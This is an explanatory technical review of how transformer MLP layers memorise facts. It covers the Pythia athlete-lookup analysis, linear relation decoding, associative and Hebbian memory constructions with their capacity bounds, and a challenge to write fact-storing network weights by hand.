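1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to find the answer. If one did, a learner could use it to make good guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
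2. Every intermediate state must therefore represent either an irrelevant macrofeature or some combination of microfeatures that has no simpler description.
3. Irrelevant macrofeatures don't explain the answer. Pythia's residual stream does carry "first name is George" all the way through the lookup, but only because layers add to the stream and seldom erase anything.
4. A circuit, in the usual sense, is a graph of simple operations whose inputs and outputs mean something. Pure lookup has no such circuit, unless one counts the full list of inputs and outputs.

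The first step is true by definition, so any weakness must be in the later steps or in the assumption that real facts fit the definition.

### A neuron as a table

A table of a neuron's activations on every athlete is equivalent to a weighted sum of microfeatures, for instance `3 * is_LeBron_James + 1 * is_Aaron_Judge + ...`. The layer's output is then a sum of such tables. In this invented example, neurons A and B push the model towards "basketball" and neuron C pushes it towards "baseball":

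| Athlete | Sport | A | B | C | A + B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | basketball | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Aaron Judge | baseball | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| George Brett | baseball | 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The total is positive for both basketball players and negative for both baseball players, but no single neuron separates the two sports. Neuron A is more active for George Brett than for Tim Duncan, B is more active for George Brett than for LeBron James, and C is more active for LeBron James than for Aaron Judge. Training only has to find numbers whose sums have the right sign. A great many sets of numbers meet that requirement, and nothing favours a set in which the individual neurons are interpretable.

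This interpretation is exact but explains almost nothing, because every neuron has such a table. In an image classifier, the table has one entry per picture. If the high entries all belong to pictures with a vertical edge on the left, "vertical edge on the left" is a much shorter description that also predicts how the neuron will respond to a new picture. Google DeepMind claims that neurons which only memorise have no such shorter description.

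The claim is a little too strong, because a microfeature can be readable by itself. If a network had one neuron for each athlete, its intermediate states would be easy to interpret. The team would presumably call this writing out the table, which is fair, but a table with each entry in a separate neuron is far more useful than one spread across all of them, because a researcher could find the entry for Michael Jordan, check it and delete it. The apparent Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B comes close to this. The argument rules out only *general* intermediate features. Finding out whether microfeatures appear singly or mixed together requires looking inside the network.

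### Purely random facts

Canary strings fit the definition of pure memorisation almost perfectly. They are random identifiers that test makers put in their files so that AI developers can recognise the files and exclude them from training data. Some models can recite them anyway. No property of the earlier characters helps predict the next one, so it is hard to see what an interpretable circuit for reciting the string would contain.

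Google DeepMind also trained small networks on pure memorisation, using one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to fixed random labels. The team knew all the data and could generate as much as they wanted, but found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia. They never published the experiments, though a commenter on the series who had corresponded with them reported that the results were uniformly negative. This supports the argument only weakly, because nobody outside the team can check what they tried.

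Other toy models sometimes develop structure without an obvious need for it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports organised, geometric representations even in models that memorise isolated facts with no statistical redundancy. A plain store of associations would have been just as compact and easier to find, so the usual explanations for such structure don't seem to work. This result counts against Google DeepMind's second step, which relies partly on the idea that a network has no need for structure that doesn't help with the task.

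In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe one form this structure can take. They trained a one-layer transformer on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, matching subjects to answers at random for each relation. Once the embeddings were large enough, one linear map per relation could read the answer from a subject's embedding almost perfectly, even for subjects held out when fitting the map. Each embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for that subject's answers, and the MLP selected the one for the relation in the question. To test this, they froze the trained network, drew a new set of random facts and rewrote only the subject embeddings to encode them. The MLP then answered many of the new questions without retraining, so it was mainly selecting answers rather than storing them.

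So random facts can leave a readable organisation behind. This is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the embeddings are a table with one row per subject. We can read the format of a row and the step that selects from it, but nothing explains why a given subject has its particular row. A real model has no row for "Michael Jordan", because the name takes two tokens, so its early MLP layers have to compute an equivalent. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a control closer to this situation, in which they fixed the embeddings at random values so that the attention and MLP weights had to hold the facts. The embeddings then contained no information about the answers, and the hidden states were only moderately readable.

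### Rules of thumb

Most facts are less random than canary strings. Google DeepMind call the middle ground "memorisation with rules of thumb". To form an English plural you usually add "s", but you have to memorise "children". Facts can also be correlated. If blue points are nearly always circles and red points nearly always crosses, memorising colour and shape together should be more efficient than memorising them separately. Both situations have relevant macrofeatures that it makes sense to look for inside the model, and only the exceptions require pure lookup.

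The researchers chose facts about athletes because recalling them seemed close to pure memorisation, but the name tokens alone allowed some better-than-chance guessing, and a name's cultural origin may be a further hint. Correlations between facts could also have helped, since Michael Jordan's team implies his league and sport. There was little sign of this in Pythia, where nine facts about him depended on mostly different neurons.

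Standard collections of facts are much less pure. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised the fact or guessed it from her Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which Meng and colleagues, among others, had used to study recall. They judged that 510 of them probably rested on surface cues, such as the origin of a name or words shared between the subject and the answer. Wikipedia page views indicated that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. These are estimates, because a cue in the prompt doesn't prove that the model used it.

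Saynova and colleagues then built cleaner sets of examples. For heuristics, they used invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything. For exact recall, they required a correct and well-known fact, no detectable cue, and an answer that stayed among the model's top three under at least five paraphrases. Only 191 facts met these criteria for GPT-2 XL. When they repeated the restoration test, exact recall depended on the middle MLP layers, as Meng and colleagues had found, whereas guesses and heuristics depended more on late MLP layers at the end of the prompt. An experiment that mixes these cases may therefore confuse interpretable shortcuts with the lookup.

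Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised material from shared mechanisms in the weights themselves. They split each MLP weight matrix into simple components and ranked these by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss responds to a small change in the component. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the main directions of the gradients leaving the matrix and of the activations entering it, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are their strengths, then

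$$\text{curvature of } u_i v_j^{\top} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

The average runs over about 20 million tokens. A component that serves a single memorised passage matters a lot there and hardly anywhere else, so its average is low. A component that many inputs rely on has a high average. The researchers removed low-curvature components from three later layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and compared its performance before and after:

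| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Factual recall falls between reasoning and recitation, as expected if it mixes general mechanisms with narrow ones. Accuracy on the most common relations hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. But the method detects narrow use rather than memorisation itself, since arithmetic follows rules and still suffered more than factual recall. The edit also affected much later layers than those where Pythia looks up an athlete's sport, so some of the damage may be to how the model extracts facts after looking them up.

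### Exceptions stored on top of rules

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that small transformers still computed a rule's answer for exceptions they had memorised, rather than keeping the exceptions in a separate table. They trained a four-layer model to add four-digit numbers, with random wrong answers for 5% of the examples. The model first learned to add, giving correct sums even for the corrupted examples, and only later memorised the wrong answers. After that, the correct first digit was still the top prediction at the third layer for about half of the corrupted examples, and the final layer replaced it with the memorised digit.

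One false example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108. The neuron that mattered most for it responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true answer, 7,564, falls in the second range. Memorising the false answer cut the neuron's activation on this example from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its broad pattern intact, so a person can still interpret the neuron as following a rule with a small exception.

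Du and colleagues also trained a model on questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", and again corrupted some of the answers. Recalling a memorised wrong answer doesn't require identifying the mentor, but the model got worse at it when they removed the mentor's identity from its internal states. They conclude that the model doesn't use a lookup mechanism, meaning one that fails when any part of its key is missing. This report uses "lookup table" more broadly, to describe what a network computes, regardless of how robustly it does so.

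A model might therefore store one fact by using another. A commenter on Google DeepMind's series gave an example from base64, a code for writing data as text, in which "VA==" stands for the letter T. A person might remember this by noticing that VA followed by T spells VAT, or value added tax. If models use such mnemonics, their lookups would have meaningful intermediate steps, although each step might apply to only one fact. That real models do this is speculation. In the corrupted examples, the model had a correct answer to build on, but it has nothing comparable when it recalls the sport of an athlete with an uninformative name.

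### Structure in the organisation

Even if no intermediate state means anything, the states may combine in a pattern. Google DeepMind suggest that a memorising network might resemble bagging, a machine-learning method that trains many weak classifiers on random samples of the data and pools their votes. Each neuron would predict an athlete's sport poorly, but its errors would be unrelated to those of other neurons, so pooling could make the result much more accurate. For example, if 101 independent classifiers are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

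The athlete experiments count against the simplest version of the voting hypothesis, in which all the neurons in the five layers vote independently, because the later layers depended on the output of the earlier ones. But the evidence doesn't rule out versions that restrict the voting to the last layers or allow some correlation between neurons. The team had the same problem with variants of the hashing hypothesis, and they see no efficient way to search through all such variants. They also doubt that confirming one would help much, because knowing that neurons vote doesn't explain what any of them contributes. Researchers have since built fact-storing MLPs by hand, whose organisation they know in advance, so the organisation of a lookup can be understood in principle.

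### Linear structure after the lookup

The clearest structure in factual recall appears once the lookup is over. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from its vector $s$ for a subject, such as Miles Davis, to the answer to a particular question, such as which instrument he plays. Many layers lie between the two, and they are far from linear. The researchers approximated all of them with one linear map and a constant:

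$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian of the model's computation, averaged over eight example subjects. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. The constant $b$ comes from the same examples, and $\beta$ corrects for $W$'s tendency to underestimate the size of the changes.

They tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, and measured how often the linear map's top answer matched the model's. For 48% of the relations, the answers matched for most subjects. They also used the map in reverse to work out how to alter a subject's vector so that the model gave a different answer. For the relations they examined closely, this worked about as well as substituting the vector of a subject who really had that answer. But the map did much worse when they applied it to the subject's raw embedding, so the early layers must do something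 to the name before its attributes can be read linearly. That fits the idea of a multi-token embedding and doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's argument, which covers the steps before an attribute becomes readable.

The maps are also less specific than they first appear. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked on relations they had not been fitted to. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation and with a university degree were partly interchangeable. The 47 separate matrices have about 788 million parameters in total, but a shared representation with fewer than a million could replace them and perform better. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as a country connected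 with the subject, rather than individual relations. Such properties are macrofeatures, and the model can use them because the lookup has already supplied them.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why some relations are much more linear than others. In OLMo-3-7B, the linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They built a second readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with no information about any relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. Linear decoding therefore seems to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector,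 although the correlation doesn't establish that the maps use this prominence. Some successes also mean little, because the tests score only the first token of an answer, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University".

Linear maps fail mostly on the relations closest to pure memorisation. Few people in the data share a father, and few companies share a chief executive, so these answers don't put subjects into large groups. Hernandez and colleagues found no linear method that matched GPT-J on more than 6% of chief executives, even though the model answered 69 of them correctly. This relation also lost the most when Merullo and colleagues removed narrow components. Unique answers can't be the whole explanation, because each capital belongs to one country and the linear map handles capitals well. Frequency may matter more. Rohweder and colleagues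 found that linear maps did better on relations whose answers are common in the training data, and capital cities come up far more often than most people's fathers.

The failures may also be partly due to how the researchers obtained the maps. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on many more examples, instead of using Jacobians from eight. On an independent set of facts that three pretrained models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes did best about three-quarters of the way through each network, long after the point where Pythia has looked up an athlete's sport.

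## How does an MLP fit so many facts into its weights?

Google DeepMind could not work out how Pythia stores facts about athletes, but researchers can also study the problem by building an MLP that stores facts themselves. The simplest design uses one neuron per fact and wastes nearly all of its weights. Denser designs come much closer to the storage capacity of trained networks by using each neuron for many unrelated facts.

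### One neuron per fact

The neuron ReLU(`is_michael` + `is_jordan` − 1) stores one fact. In a real model the names are directions in the residual stream, so the neuron needs one weight per dimension to read the name and another per dimension to write the sport. In Pythia 2.8B, that makes 2 × 2,560 = 5,120 weights per fact. The model has about 328,000 neurons across all its MLP layers, so at one neuron per fact it could store at most that many names, and that would use every neuron.

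A fact contains far less information than 5,120 weights can hold. If there are 1,024 possible answers, picking one takes 10 bits. Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) gives a rate of about 2 bits per parameter for a small network trained on a random table of bits, and Ziming Liu's *Memory 2* (2026) gives about 2.4 for a two-layer MLP. At 2 bits per parameter, a 10-bit fact needs only five parameters, so the one-neuron design uses about a thousand times more than it needs. The Michael Jordan neuron could also output his team and college along with his sport, but it would have to store about a thousand facts to close the gap.

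The same counting gives a lower limit on the number of parameters any design needs. With $F$ facts and $V$ possible answers there are $V^F$ different fact sets, and telling them apart takes $F \log_2 V$ bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as $F \log V$. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues point out in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) that several earlier studies found that the number of parameters trained language models need grows at this rate, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

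Theorists still use inefficient stores when they want something easy to analyse. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) give three neurons to every subject-answer pair. One of the three reads the subject and any relation that links the pair, squares the result, and writes the answer. If the query contains both the subject and the right relation, the neuron computes $(1+1)^2 = 4$, while every wrong answer receives a total of only 2. This works without interference because all the embeddings are perpendicular. Huang and colleagues note that a much smaller store is possible if embeddings may overlap.

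### Adding facts together

The cheaper store starts from an old idea, the associative memory. Give each input $x$ a vector $e_x$ and each answer $y$ a vector $u_y$, and let $f(x)$ be the right answer for $x$. One matrix can then hold all the facts as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that turns $e_x$ into $u_{f(x)}$ and turns anything perpendicular to $e_x$ into zero. To recall a fact, multiply $W$ by $e_x$ and choose the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. With vectors of length 1, the score of answer $y$ is

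$$u_y^{\top} W e_x = \underbrace{u_y \cdot u_{f(x)}}_{\text{the fact itself}} + \underbrace{\sum_{x' \neq x} (u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})(e_{x'} \cdot e_x)}_{\text{interference from all other facts}}$$

For the right answer, the first part is 1. The second part would be zero if all the inputs were perpendicular, but then the matrix could store only $d$ facts in $d$ dimensions.

Superposition lets the matrix hold many more facts than it has dimensions if the vectors are random, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical dot product between two random unit vectors is about 0.03, and each interfering term is the product of two such dot products, or about 0.001. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel. With 10,000 facts, ten times the number of dimensions, they add up to about 0.1, far below the signal of 1. With a million facts, the interference is about as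 large as the signal, and recall fails. The limit is therefore roughly $d^2$ facts, which is also the number of weights in the matrix. It is somewhat lower in practice because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong one, and the highest interference among 10,000 wrong answers is nearly four times the typical amount.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved a version of this estimate in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. For random embeddings, the matrix recalls all $N$ facts with high probability if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition as $d^2 \gg N(\log N)^4$. This probably overstates the requirement, since the memories that Nichani and colleagues trained needed only about $N \log N$ parameters.

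The theorem assumes that no two inputs share an answer. If many do, the capacity can fall as low as $d$, because facts with the same answer push in the same direction and their interference no longer cancels. Matching athletes to their sports is an extreme case, because hundreds of athletes share each answer.

### What the nonlinearity adds

Names cause a further problem for a linear memory, because the vector for "Michael Jordan" is a sum of two parts that other names share. Suppose that the four name parts have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that the memory stores "basketball" for the two real players and "none" for the two invented names. When the query is "Michael Jordan", each stored name contributes its answer in proportion to its similarity to the query:

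| Stored name | Answer | Similarity | Similarity squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 2 | 4 |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | none | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | none | 1 | 1 |

With plain similarities, "basketball" and "none" tie at 2. With squared similarities, "basketball" wins 4 to 2, and the outputs for the other three names are also correct. Squaring also reduces interference between unrelated inputs, since an overlap of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.001 while an exact match stays at 1.

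An MLP can compute these powers approximately. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, each of the $m$ neurons gets a random input vector $w_i$, and its output vector is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, h_k(w_i \cdot e_x)$$

where $h_k$ is a fixed polynomial of degree $k$. Summed over many neurons, the random parts average out, and the layer's output for $x$ is close to

$$\sum_{x'} u_{f(x')}\, (e_x \cdot e_{x'})^k$$

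This is the same memory as before, with each similarity raised to the power $k$. Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP can store a number of facts proportional to its parameter count, up to logarithmic factors. The matrix already stored as many facts per parameter when the inputs were unrelated. The MLP's advantage is that its capacity isn't tied to $d^2$, because the layer can have any number of neurons.

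However, the powers of the logarithm are large. According to Dugan and colleagues, this construction is guaranteed to work with $F \log^{12} F$ parameters when every fact has its own answer, compared with the theoretical minimum of $F \log F$.

### Encoding answers as short codes

Dugan and colleagues removed the extra logarithms by splitting the work into two steps. An encoder maps each input to a short code for its answer, and a decoder expands the code into a full output vector.

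They design the codes first. For each answer, they find the output direction $u_i$ that best separates it from all the others, which isn't always the direction of the answer's own vector. For example, if one answer vector points the same way as another but is twice as long, outputting the shorter vector selects the longer one. The best output for the shorter one points in the opposite direction. They then draw a random $d \times m$ matrix $D$, where $m$ now stands for the code's length, and use $D^{\top} u_i$ as the code. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so multiplying the code by $D$ gives an output that still selects the right answer. The code needs only about $\log V$ numbers for $V$ answers if the answer vectors aren't too tightly clustered.

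The encoder has to produce these numbers exactly. It is a gated MLP with a separate group of neurons for each number in the code. The gates are random and held fixed, so each group's output depends linearly on its remaining weights. Each fact then gives one linear equation in those weights, and the equations generally have a solution if there are at least as many adjustable weights as facts. Each number in the code needs about two parameters per fact, so the whole MLP needs on the order of $F \log V$ parameters.

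Dugan and colleagues illustrate the encoder with a special case in which each input is a pair $(i, j)$ of different indices, represented by a vector with 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU gates switch off every neuron except number $i$, and that neuron uses its weight for position $j$, which holds the answer's number with the sign reversed. The weight matrix is then a table with one row per neuron and one entry per pair. With $d$ neurons it stores $d(d-1)$ numbers, and each neuron handles all the pairs that begin with its index. For general inputs the weights no longer form such a table, because the solution of the equations mixes all the facts together.

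They call the separation between answers the decodability:

$$\rho(V) = \max_{u} \min_{i \neq j} \frac{\langle v_i - v_j,\, u_i\rangle}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_i - v_j\|}$$

This quantity predicted how large an MLP had to be, with an $R^2$ above 97%, for the MLPs they constructed and for those they trained by gradient descent. The trained networks are therefore subject to the same geometric constraint, but they may not use the same codes. On random embeddings, the construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than that of Nichani and colleagues, but about 20 times more than a trained MLP.

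### A memory built from random neurons

Garcia and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found a simpler design that also reaches the optimal growth rate. They call it a Hebbian memory, after the classical name for a sum of outer products. Two random matrices $A$ and $G$ turn an input $x$ into $m$ neuron activations, $\phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx$. The output matrix adds up all the facts:

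$$B = \sum_{i} v_{f(i)}\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

In this construction, which involves no training, the keys $k_i$ are the inputs and the values $v_j$ are the answers. For a query $q$, $B\phi(q)$ is a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by $K(k_i, q) = \phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(q)$. This weight approximates the squared similarity between the stored key and the query.

The new part of their analysis concerns the margin, the amount by which the right answer beats a wrong answer $j$:

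$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{\langle v_{f(i)} - v_j,\, v_{f(i)} \rangle\, K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} \langle v_{f(i)} - v_j,\, v_{f(t)} \rangle\, K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

They call interference cross-talk. For random keys and values, the signal is about 1 and the cross-talk is at most a constant times $\sqrt{F \log F/(md)}$. The square root arises because, with $m$ random neurons, the estimate of each squared similarity is off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, two random answer vectors overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and $F$ such errors with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{F}$ times one of them. The store works as long as $md$ exceeds a constant multiple of $F \log F$. Since the layer has about $3md$ parameters, this is the optimal rate. When capacity is counted in bits instead of parameters, the store falls short of the optimum by one logarithmic factor.

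Real embeddings cluster, so an MLP needs more parameters to store the same number of facts. Garcia and colleagues account for this with factors for how much the keys overlap, how much the values overlap, and whether facts with overlapping keys also have overlapping values.

The margin also matters because the query that reaches the MLP is usually the stored key plus noise from other tokens in the sentence, and this noise increases with the number of distracting tokens. An MLP that stores its facts with little margin gives wrong answers when the input shifts slightly. Garcia and colleagues showed that a transformer block still retrieves facts at the optimal rate if the noise stays below about $\sqrt{d/(F \log F)}$.

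Their most efficient version replaces the random matrices with ones fitted to the keys and values by least squares. At the same number of facts, it needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues when the MLPs stood alone, and 15 to 63 times fewer inside a transformer block. Trained MLPs are still more efficient than any of these:

| MLP | Parameters relative to a trained MLP |
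|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | about 20 times |
| The same design, with encoder and decoder trained | about 4 times |
| Garcia and colleagues, least-squares version | 6 to 10 times |
| The same, inside a transformer block | up to 3 times |

All of these experiments used synthetic facts and small models. In that setting, an MLP from either group can replace the trained one and supply a one-layer transformer with its facts.

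### What a single neuron holds

Deleting one neuron from the one-neuron-per-fact store deletes one fact. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the formula for $v_i$ runs over every fact in the store, so deleting a neuron weakens all of them slightly. The same is true of the columns of $B$ in the Hebbian memory. A neuron's output vector there blends "basketball", "Paris" and thousands of other answers in proportions set by random numbers, so no label would describe it.

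In these two designs, the facts remain separate in the sense that subtracting one outer product removes one fact. But the matrix alone isn't enough to identify those outer products, because any matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of outer products in infinitely many ways. Finding the right ones requires the keys, and anyone who has the keys can get the facts by querying the layer. When the weights come from solving equations for all the facts at once, as in the encoder, the facts aren't separate even in this sense, because changing one can alter the whole solution.

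If an MLP layer in a real model worked like this, a transcoder could not find the facts by identifying the right neurons. It could represent them with one latent per name, but each latent would need as many weights as a neuron in the simplest design, with one weight per dimension to read the name and another to write the answer. The transcoder would then lose the compression that makes dense storage worthwhile.

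### A challenge to write the weights by hand

The capacity theorems mostly assume unrelated inputs, but names share parts. In 2026, two interpretability researchers set a public challenge with inputs that share parts. The network takes two tokens and has to predict a label. A program lists all possible pairs, shuffles them, keeps the first $n$, and divides them as evenly as possible among the labels. The labels follow no pattern, so the network can only memorise them. Entrants have to produce the weights without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser, on the grounds that people who understand how a network stores facts should be able to store them without training it.

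The organisers trained one-layer models with every combination of components switched on or off to decide which parts of a transformer the challenge needed. They measured how many pairs each model could learn perfectly. Adding the MLP raised the number by 60% to 373%, more than any other change. Attention contributed almost nothing beyond bringing the two tokens together, and replacing it with a sum of two embeddings, one for each position, worked as well or better. Normalisation layers (which rescale each vector to a standard size) increased the number by 79% to 174% in models without an MLP, but by at most 42% in models with one. Like the MLP, these layers are nonlinear, so they may partly serve the same function.

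These figures measure how much a network learns in training, which is sometimes less than it can hold. In one configuration with an MLP, the network never learned more than 504 pairs in training. But when a reader of the challenge copied in the weights of a similar model that had learned 672, the network got all 672 right.

The organisers therefore kept only the MLP. Each token has a weight into every neuron, with separate weights for the first and second positions, and each neuron has a weight to every label:

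$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i U_{y,i}\, \text{ReLU}(a_i + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights from the two tokens into neuron $i$. This model is close to the effective model that Google DeepMind extracted from Pythia, but has one layer instead of five.

The organisers' own entry gives each label a set of neurons. The sets overlap because there are too few neurons for each label to have its own, and a single neuron generally can't represent a label by itself. A label wins when all its neurons are silent. A ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero, so silent neurons all have the same value. Active neurons can have any positive value, so if a label won when all its neurons were active, a wrong label with a few very active neurons could outscore the right one.

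To set the input weights of one neuron, they list all the facts whose labels use it. The most frequent first tokens in the list get a weight of −1, and so do the most frequent second tokens. If a fact on the list contains neither, both of its tokens get 0. All remaining tokens get +1. Suppose, for example, that a neuron belongs to the label "basketball" and that the facts include Michael Jordan, Michael Cooper, Magic Johnson, Larry Johnson and Tim Duncan. "Michael" and "Johnson" get −1, and "Tim" and "Duncan" get 0:

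| Name | Sport | Weights | Sum | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | −1, +1 | 0 | silent |
| Larry Johnson | basketball | +1, −1 | 0 | silent |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | 0, 0 | 0 | silent |
| Tiger Woods | golf | +1, +1 | 2 | active |
| Michael Phelps | swimming | −1, +1 | 0 | silent |

The method ensures that the neuron is inactive for every basketball player. Each neuron has the same negative output weight to all of its labels and no effect on other labels. When the input is Tiger Woods, this neuron lowers the score of "basketball". The right label always scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active.

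This neuron doesn't rule out basketball for Michael Phelps, so another basketball neuron has to. The other basketball neurons can differ from this one because each belongs to a different selection of labels, which changes its list of facts and therefore its most frequent tokens. The scheme can make a mistake only if all the neurons for a wrong label are inactive at once.

The organisers increased the model's dimension $d$, and the rest of the network with it, and measured how the number of stored facts grew. The number of parameters grows roughly as $d^2$, so an exponent near 2 means a roughly constant number of facts per parameter:

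| Weights | Exponent at 90% accuracy | Facts stored at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.97 | – |
| Written by hand | 1.93 | about 9.7 times fewer than trained |
| Input weights by hand, output weights trained | 2.04 | about 3.5 times fewer than trained |

At 90% accuracy the hand-written network therefore scales almost as well as a trained one, with a constant disadvantage. When the organisers required every answer to be right, it fell further behind as the models grew, and at one size it stored about 27 times fewer facts. The half-trained version consistently stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than the trained network at both thresholds. It did much better than a network with random input weights and trained output weights, so the rule for choosing the input weights must help.

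Shortly before publishing, the organisers came across the construction by Dugan and colleagues. In preliminary tests, an adapted version stored more facts than either of the organisers' own versions, but still far fewer than a trained network. The organisers didn't adopt it because gradient descent seemed unlikely to produce anything similar.

One of the organisers later wrote in a comment, from memory, that AI agents working on the challenge had found hand-coded solutions that seemed to perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The organiser wanted to finish checking these solutions before publishing them. Meanwhile, the agents had the harder goal of finding solutions whose weights and neuron activity also look like those of a trained network.

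### Do trained networks store facts like this?

Even if a construction had the same capacity as a trained network, it might work differently. The silent-neuron scheme almost certainly does. When the organisers compared it with networks trained on the same facts, the trained ones seemed to represent labels by patterns of *active* neurons. Their input weights formed a narrow cluster at zero and two broader clusters, one positive and one negative, rather than taking three exact values. These weights were much more spread out when the network had to store as many facts as it could. Most of the trained networks' output weights were clearly positive or negative, whereas those in the hand-written network are all negative or zero.

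Trained toy networks may also combine several methods. *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first name and surname. Some of its neurons shared the work in superposition, as in the paper's handcrafted mechanism, but others followed a strategy without superposition. In its purest form, that strategy needs only two neurons for any number of pairs. For example, if each first name has a single surname, we can number the pairs, then add the first name's number and subtract the surname's. The total $s$ is zero only for valid pairs, which two neurons can detect by computing ReLU($s$) + ReLU($-s$). The number of neurons is a poor measure of capacity here, because the information is in the digits of the weights, and more pairs require more digits.

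Boris the Brave's network for memorising a random table spread its solution fairly evenly across all its neurons. The best construction he could find stored 1.58 bits per parameter, compared with the network's 2, so he could not fully explain how the network worked. Ziming Liu's figure of 2.4 bits is also unexplained. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that theoretical constructions for related tasks, in which a network computes with features in superposition, generally rely on sparse weights. These limit interference because each neuron reads only a few inputs. A trained network's weights don't have to be sparse, because they don't have to make a proof easier.

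There is some reason to think that training can produce associative memories. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss yields exactly the sum of outer products. Garcia and colleagues prove that *any* MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory, if one first rescales its neurons' activations to remove their correlations. But this second result has little bearing on how a trained network stores facts, because it applies equally to an MLP that has learned to add numbers. The examples need only be varied enough to exercise all the neurons, and the stored "answers" are the layer's own outputs on those examples.

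Their construction also differs from real layers in how many neurons are active. It has no threshold, so practically every neuron is active on every input, whereas at least half were inactive on a typical input in the model Geva and colleagues examined. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, lists how pretrained language models store facts as an open question.

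Capacity results don't settle which part of a transformer holds the facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store them in its attention weights instead of its MLP, using nearly the same number of parameters, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained one that stored them in its embeddings. For Pythia's athletes, the evidence that the MLPs store the facts comes from the experiments on the model itself. Those experiments also found the diffuse effects we would expect if the facts were stored densely, but several overlapping mechanisms in a layer could produce much the same effects.

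## Why can a single latent not stand for "plays basketball"?

A transcoder would give the shortest account of the athlete lookup if one latent fired for every basketball player and wrote "basketball". At the layers where the lookup begins, no latent can do this without also firing for people who don't play basketball. A latent's encoder adds up evidence from the first name and the surname, so it has the same problem as the neuron in Google DeepMind's argument for hashing, which also reads the names as a sum.

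### The parallelogram constraint

A latent with encoder direction $w$ and bias $b$ has the pre-activation $h(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the value before the nonlinearity. Suppose that $x$ is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, as in the input to Pythia's MLP 2. Then

$$h(\text{Michael Jordan}) + h(\text{Tim Duncan}) = h(\text{Michael Duncan}) + h(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because each side contains the same four name parts and two biases. As with that neuron, a latent that fires for both real players must fire for at least one of the invented names.

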